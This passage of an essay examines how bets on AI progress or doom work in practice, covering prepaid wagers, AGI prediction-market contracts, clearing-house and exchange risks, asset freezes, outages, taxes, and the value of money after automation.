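This is a real rate, because the payout is also adjusted for inflation. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan describes the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, since above that he could double his money without Yudkowsky's help. He has been right so far. The ten-year real yield was around 0.4% when he paid and 2.91% in early December 2026.

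### Paying the pessimist first

In an ordinary bet the loser pays once the result is known, which doesn't work if the result is the end of the world. The forum post *Betting on bad futures* explains this problem and a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. Suppose Alice thinks the world will end in a year, and Bob doesn't. If Alice is right, Bob can't pay her, so she has no reason to bet even if she is certain. But if Bob pays her today, she can enjoy the money for a year, and if she is wrong she pays him back a larger sum.

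The pessimist has to spend the money to benefit from the bet, because savings are worthless if the pessimist is right. Suppose Yudkowsky values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, after inflation. He then comes out ahead if he puts the chance of doom above 50%, since he expects to repay less than $100 on average. If he discounts future dollars by 2% a year, a chance of 35% is enough.

A bank loan works the same way. In 2017 an American homeowner could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of about 2%, much less than Yudkowsky is paying. Anyone who could get such a loan should prefer it to Caplan's offer, however likely they think doom is. The bet is therefore weak evidence of the odds either man would give. Yudkowsky also had another motive, which the terms required Caplan to mention. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky wanted to exploit that record to keep the world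 in existence.

Prepayment also moves the risk of default from the pessimist to the optimist, so Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky for 13 years. The terms pass the debt to Yudkowsky's main heir if that heir inherits more than $200. Collateral would make Caplan safer, but a pessimist who has to lock up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend than before. Reputation is probably enough to secure $200 between two well-known writers, but it would be a poor guarantee for $2 million.

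Yudkowsky wins only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface. If AI took control and let people live, he would still owe the money.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) announces a second wager on the same terms, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid Colburn $250 and will get $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. That is a real return of at least about 19% a year, since the bet runs for less than four years. Caplan adds that he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain of doom by 2030. But someone who puts the chance at 20% would expect to lose money on Colburn's terms, because they would have an 80% chance of repaying.

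Few of the market positions that bet on early AI give the bettor money to spend at once. A fixed-rate mortgage does. Short-selling bonds also raises cash at the start, but the broker keeps it as collateral.

Caplan has a third bet, with Holden Karnofsky, that pays after the outcome is known. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has dramatically changed the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. He can win, for example, if inflation-adjusted world output reaches at least four times an earlier level. Caplan decides whether it plausibly has, so Karnofsky is relying on his opponent's honesty as well as his solvency. If output has quadrupled by then, the $5,000 may also matter much less to Karnofsky.

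### Contracts on AGI

Traders in a prediction market don't have to trust each other, because both sides pay in full before the event. If "yes" costs 12 cents, one trader puts in 12 cents, another puts in 88, and the winner gets the dollar. Neither side can default or receive a margin call. But the money stays locked up until the contract settles, so these contracts are useless for betting on extinction, since no winner would be alive to collect.

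The contracts on offer also pay out on something narrower than transformative AI. On Polymarket, traders can bet on whether OpenAI will announce by the end of 2026 that it has created artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* gives the wording, under which official information from OpenAI is the main evidence and a consensus of credible reporting also counts. Kalshi's version relies on OpenAI alone, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*

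A "yes" contract on OpenAI announcing AGI pays nothing if Anthropic or Google builds it first. OpenAI might also build AGI without calling it that, or announce AGI because of a model that changes the economy little. An OpenAI employee who knows the date of an announcement in advance could be betting against the contract holder. Drew mentions in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies have been scrambling to stop staff from betting with confidential information.

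Polymarket settles disputed outcomes through a system called UMA. An approved user proposes a result and puts up a deposit, and if others keep challenging it, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote. In March 2025 they voted that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States when it hadn't, after one large holder cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket agreed that the result was wrong but gave no refunds. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* points out that the AGI contract lists several kinds of evidence but doesn't specify which takes precedence if they conflict.

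The sums are small. By early June 2026, 504 people had traded $78,000 of the contract, and only about $9,000 was available to trade against. A $1,000 bet on "yes" at 12 cents would pay $8,333 if it won, but placing it might well push up the price. The previous year's contract attracted more trading, with $358,000 from 1,000 traders, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. Drew reports that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in one week.

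Locking up money also distorts the prices of longer contracts. In April 2026, "yes" on Kalshi cost 15 cents for an announcement by OpenAI before 2027, 26 cents for one before 2028 and 44 cents for one before 2030. A trader who was sure that OpenAI would make no such announcement before 2030, and who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, would have paid at most about 87 cents that month for a "no" contract that paid a dollar at the end of 2029. If the exchange pays no interest, the price of "yes" could therefore stay around 13 cents even if every trader thought an announcement impossible. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions, which reduces the distortion.

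### From the loser's account to the winner's

On larger markets, the loser hasn't paid in full beforehand, so the winner depends on a chain of firms for payment. Suppose an investor has sold futures on $100,000 of long-dated Treasury bonds, and yields jump two percentage points in a week, earning the investor about $26,000. The buyers who lost this money owe it to their clearing members, the banks and large brokers that deal directly with the clearing house. Those firms pay the clearing house, which pays the winner's clearing member, which credits the winner's broker.

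Daily settlement moves most of the $26,000 to the broker by the end of the week, so the bigger danger is then that the broker itself fails. When the futures broker MF Global went bankrupt in October 2011, about $1.6 billion of its customers' money was missing. The customers eventually got everything back, but some waited two and a half years, until 2014. A delay that long could outlast the period in which an AI bettor most needs the money.

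In the US, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 of missing shares and cash if a stockbroker fails, but it doesn't cover futures accounts. Federal deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 at each bank, so somebody who turned $50,000 into $5 million would have to divide it among 20 banks to insure all of it, or buy Treasury bills instead.

If a clearing member can't pay, the clearing house absorbs the loss in a fixed order. In the table, a member owes $1,000 million and pays nothing. The amounts are invented, and the details vary between clearing houses.

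| Source of money, in order | Amount used | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral that the failed member had deposited | $600 million | $400 million |
| The failed member's share of a common default fund | $50 million | $350 million |
| The clearing house's own money | $20 million | $330 million |
| The other members' shares of the default fund | $250 million | $80 million |
| An extra payment that the clearing house demands from the other members | $80 million | $0 |

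If the other members can't make the last payment, many clearing houses may pay winners less than they are owed, or cancel contracts. If $80 million were missing, winners owed $1,000 million would receive 92 cents on the dollar.

An electricity bet tested this order in September 2018. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded with his own money, had bet that German and Nordic power prices would move closer together. They moved sharply apart, and his losses exceeded his collateral by €114 million. Nasdaq Clearing paid €7 million of this, the other members paid €107 million, and the traders on the winning side got their money in full. But one trader caused that whole loss, whereas a sudden shock from AI could hit several large banks together, and the same banks belong to most of the big clearing houses. Clearing houses have also failed outright, in Paris in 1974 and Kuala Lumpur in 1983.

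### The exchange that cancelled the trades

An exchange may cancel winning trades before the clearing house runs out of money. The London Metal Exchange (LME) did this in March 2022, and the hedge fund Elliott said it lost $456 million in profits.

Elliott decided in the third quarter of 2021 that nickel would become more expensive, and bought call options with strikes between $23,000 and $27,000 a tonne. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then raised fears of a shortage, and traders who had shorted nickel rushed to buy it back. The price closed at $48,078 on 7 March. Elliott was selling by 6:08 the next morning, when the price had reached $101,365.

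*Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024), a Court of Appeal judgment, shows how close the clearing house came to using its default procedure. At those prices, members would have had to provide another $19.75 billion by nine o'clock. The LME expected at least five to default and thought four more were at risk, when it knew of only one default since 2010. To close a failed member's short position, the clearing house would have had to buy nickel, raising the price and causing more defaults, which its chief executive called a "death spiral".

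The LME suspended trading at 8:15 and, shortly after noon, cancelled every trade made since midnight. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* puts the cancelled trades at $12 billion. The market stayed shut until 16 March.

A trader with the right to buy at $25,000 a tonne who sold at the closing price on 7 March made about $23,000 a tonne and kept it. A second trader with the same right who sold at $80,000 the next morning would have made $55,000 a tonne, but the exchange cancelled that sale. The second trader still had the option and could try to sell again at the market price when trading reopened.

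Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued. They lost in November 2023, Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025. Three other groups of investors then dropped their claims, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review*. The exchange's rules allowed it to cancel trades, and anyone who trades there, even through a broker, accepts those rules. British law also protects exchanges from paying damages for regulatory decisions unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that Elliott's agreements counted as property, but the exchange had always had the power to cancel them.

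The financial regulator later fined the LME £9.2 million for poor controls during the crisis, but the fine did not compensate Elliott. US exchanges can cancel trades too. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, they cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from the price just before the crash.

This precedent should worry anyone betting on AI. Nickel doubled within hours, for reasons the exchange couldn't identify at the time, and losing traders couldn't pay. A sudden AI advance might do the same to chip rents or to the shares of a small AI company, and the holder of a far-off call option is betting on such a move.

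### Shares that foreigners couldn't sell

An investor may also be unable to sell a share even when nobody disputes that they own it. Foreigners held Russian shares worth about $86 billion at the end of 2021. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its central bank told brokers to stop selling securities for foreign clients. The Moscow exchange stopped trading shares for almost a month, and when it reopened, foreigners from countries that had imposed sanctions still couldn't sell. Their dividends went into restricted accounts in Russia.

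Many foreigners instead held depositary receipts, which traded in London and represented shares that a bank kept in Russia. Receipts for Sberbank, the country's largest bank, fell from about $14 in mid-February to a few cents before the London Stock Exchange suspended trading in them on 3 March. The index company MSCI then removed Russian shares from its indexes at a price of practically zero.

Most of the companies survived. By September 2023 the main Moscow index was back above its level just before the invasion, and Russians could sell at those prices, but a foreigner who had correctly predicted the recovery gained nothing they could spend. Western governments have frozen assets as well. Euroclear, a custodian in Belgium, holds roughly €190 billion that belongs to Russia's central bank and is not allowed to hand it over.

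Some important AI companies are in places where something similar could happen. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is in Taiwan. If China blockaded the island, chips might become extremely valuable elsewhere while foreign owners of TSMC shares couldn't sell their shares or collect a dividend. An American who owns shares in a Chinese AI developer needs both governments to keep allowing the investment.

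### Outages and broken codes

AI could also damage the payment system. Mueller (2026) reported in June, in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money.

On Monday 16 November, thousands of customers had trouble reaching their accounts at several large US banks. Users reported banks including Bank of America, Chase, U.S. Bank, Wells Fargo and Truist as down (Associated Press, *Customers at major U.S. banks report difficulty with some online services*, 2026). A software bug at JPMorgan Chase caused the problem. The bank denied a cyberattack and said other banks had delays only in dealings with Chase (Bussewitz and Sweet, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, 2026). Some payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between people, arrived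 late. Transactions were back to normal that evening, according to the Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions* (2026).

None of these reports mentions a failure in share trading, settlement or custody, and Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq three days later. The outage inconvenienced anyone who needed cash that Monday. It is weak evidence about what a deliberate attack would do, because JPMorgan knew where the fault was and nobody was trying to prevent the repair.

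The cryptography findings of December 2026 could be more serious, because banks and exchanges use encryption to check who is giving an order. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the companies see no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. A US official told them that "bank accounts are not being drained".

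Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. This trading took place on ordinary, working markets, and there was no sign by 5 December that the findings had interrupted settlement or let anyone steal from a custodian.

Broken encryption would put cryptocurrency at greater risk than a bank account. If a thief forges a customer's order, the bank has other records of who owned the money and can often reverse the payment. On a blockchain, anyone who can produce a valid digital signature can normally move the money, and nobody can simply undo the transfer. Polymarket pays winners in digital dollars on a blockchain, so someone who won a bet there on rapid AI progress could lose the winnings if that progress also allowed thieves to break the encryption.

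### Governments and large winnings

A government can take part of the gain even if every firm in the chain pays. In the Second World War, the United States taxed companies' excess profits at rates of up to 95%. In 2023, after the war in Ukraine had raised power prices, Britain introduced a 45% levy on electricity generators' revenue above £75 per megawatt-hour. If AI's demand for power also raised prices, owners of power plants could expect similar taxes.

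A special tax changes which bets are worth making. Without tax, a $100 position that pays $1,000 breaks even at a 10% chance of success. A 24% tax on the $900 profit leaves the winner with $784 and raises the break-even chance to 12.8%. A special tax of 70% leaves $370 and raises it to 27%.

The US gold recall of 1933 is a closer match for confiscating a winning bet. Many Americans had bought gold because they expected the dollar to lose value. That April, President Roosevelt ordered them to hand over nearly all of it at $20.67 an ounce, and in January 1934 the government raised the official price to $35. They were right about the price, but the government got the 69% gain. Congress also cancelled contract clauses that promised some creditors repayment in gold, and the Supreme Court let the cancellation stand in 1935.

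If a government nationalised an AI developer, shareholders could receive anything from a generous price to nothing. When Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, the bank's shareholders received nothing. Shareholders in a successful AI company would have a much better claim to compensation, but a government that considered the company a military necessity might base the price on its value before the breakthrough.

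Governments and exchanges can also halt trading. US exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and close for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%. These pauses do little harm to someone who owns shares outright, but a longer closure could ruin an investor whose option expires or whose loan is due before trading resumes. The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months at the start of the First World War.

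### What would the money buy?

OpenAI used to warn investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. That warning applied to an unusual structure, which OpenAI has since replaced with more ordinary shares that it is preparing to list. Raising money from the public doesn't prove that a developer expects wealth to matter after AGI, since it has to pay for chips now.

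Money may be nearly useless if AI and robots can make almost anything at very low cost, because people may then have most of what they want whether or not they bet. A winning bet would also pay out when everybody was getting richer, so an extra dollar would matter less. If AI took control instead, it might have no reason to respect anyone's financial assets.

Other people expect wealth to matter more than ever. Most households live mainly on wages, and employers won't pay a person much more than AI costs to do the same job. The income would go instead to the owners of chips, power plants and land. In late 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that full automation would make inequality grow without limit unless governments taxed capital heavily.

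These views differ mostly over how much of the income people would share. Suppose the average household earns $100,000 today, and full automation raises that average to $1 million, all of it paid to owners of capital. A government might tax that income and divide the proceeds equally.

| Tax on income from capital | Income of a household with no capital | Income of a household with a tenth of the average capital |
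|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $550,000 |

Without the tax, a household with a modest amount of capital has a normal income, while a household without capital has none. Even a 10% tax gives the household without capital as much as the average household earns today. With a 50% tax, both households are rich by today's standards, and the one with capital has only a tenth more income. Full automation on this scale would make it cheap to prevent poverty, but somebody would still have to decide to do it, and workers who can no longer strike may have less influence over that decision.

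A bettor can't count on keeping the winnings in the scenario where capital matters most, because voters would then also have the strongest reason to tax or seize it. A better reason to want the money may be to get through the years before a government agrees on generous payments to its citizens. A programmer could lose a job in 2028 and wait until 2032 for that agreement, and $200,000 would be extremely useful in between.

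Some things would also stay scarce. AI can't make more beachfront in Malibu, and if everyone's income rises tenfold, the price of that land may rise at least as much. For some purposes, the money has to arrive early. A donor who wants to fund research into controlling AI needs it while researchers can still affect the outcome. For this donor, $100,000 in 2027 could easily be worth more than $10 million the year after AI takes over the research.
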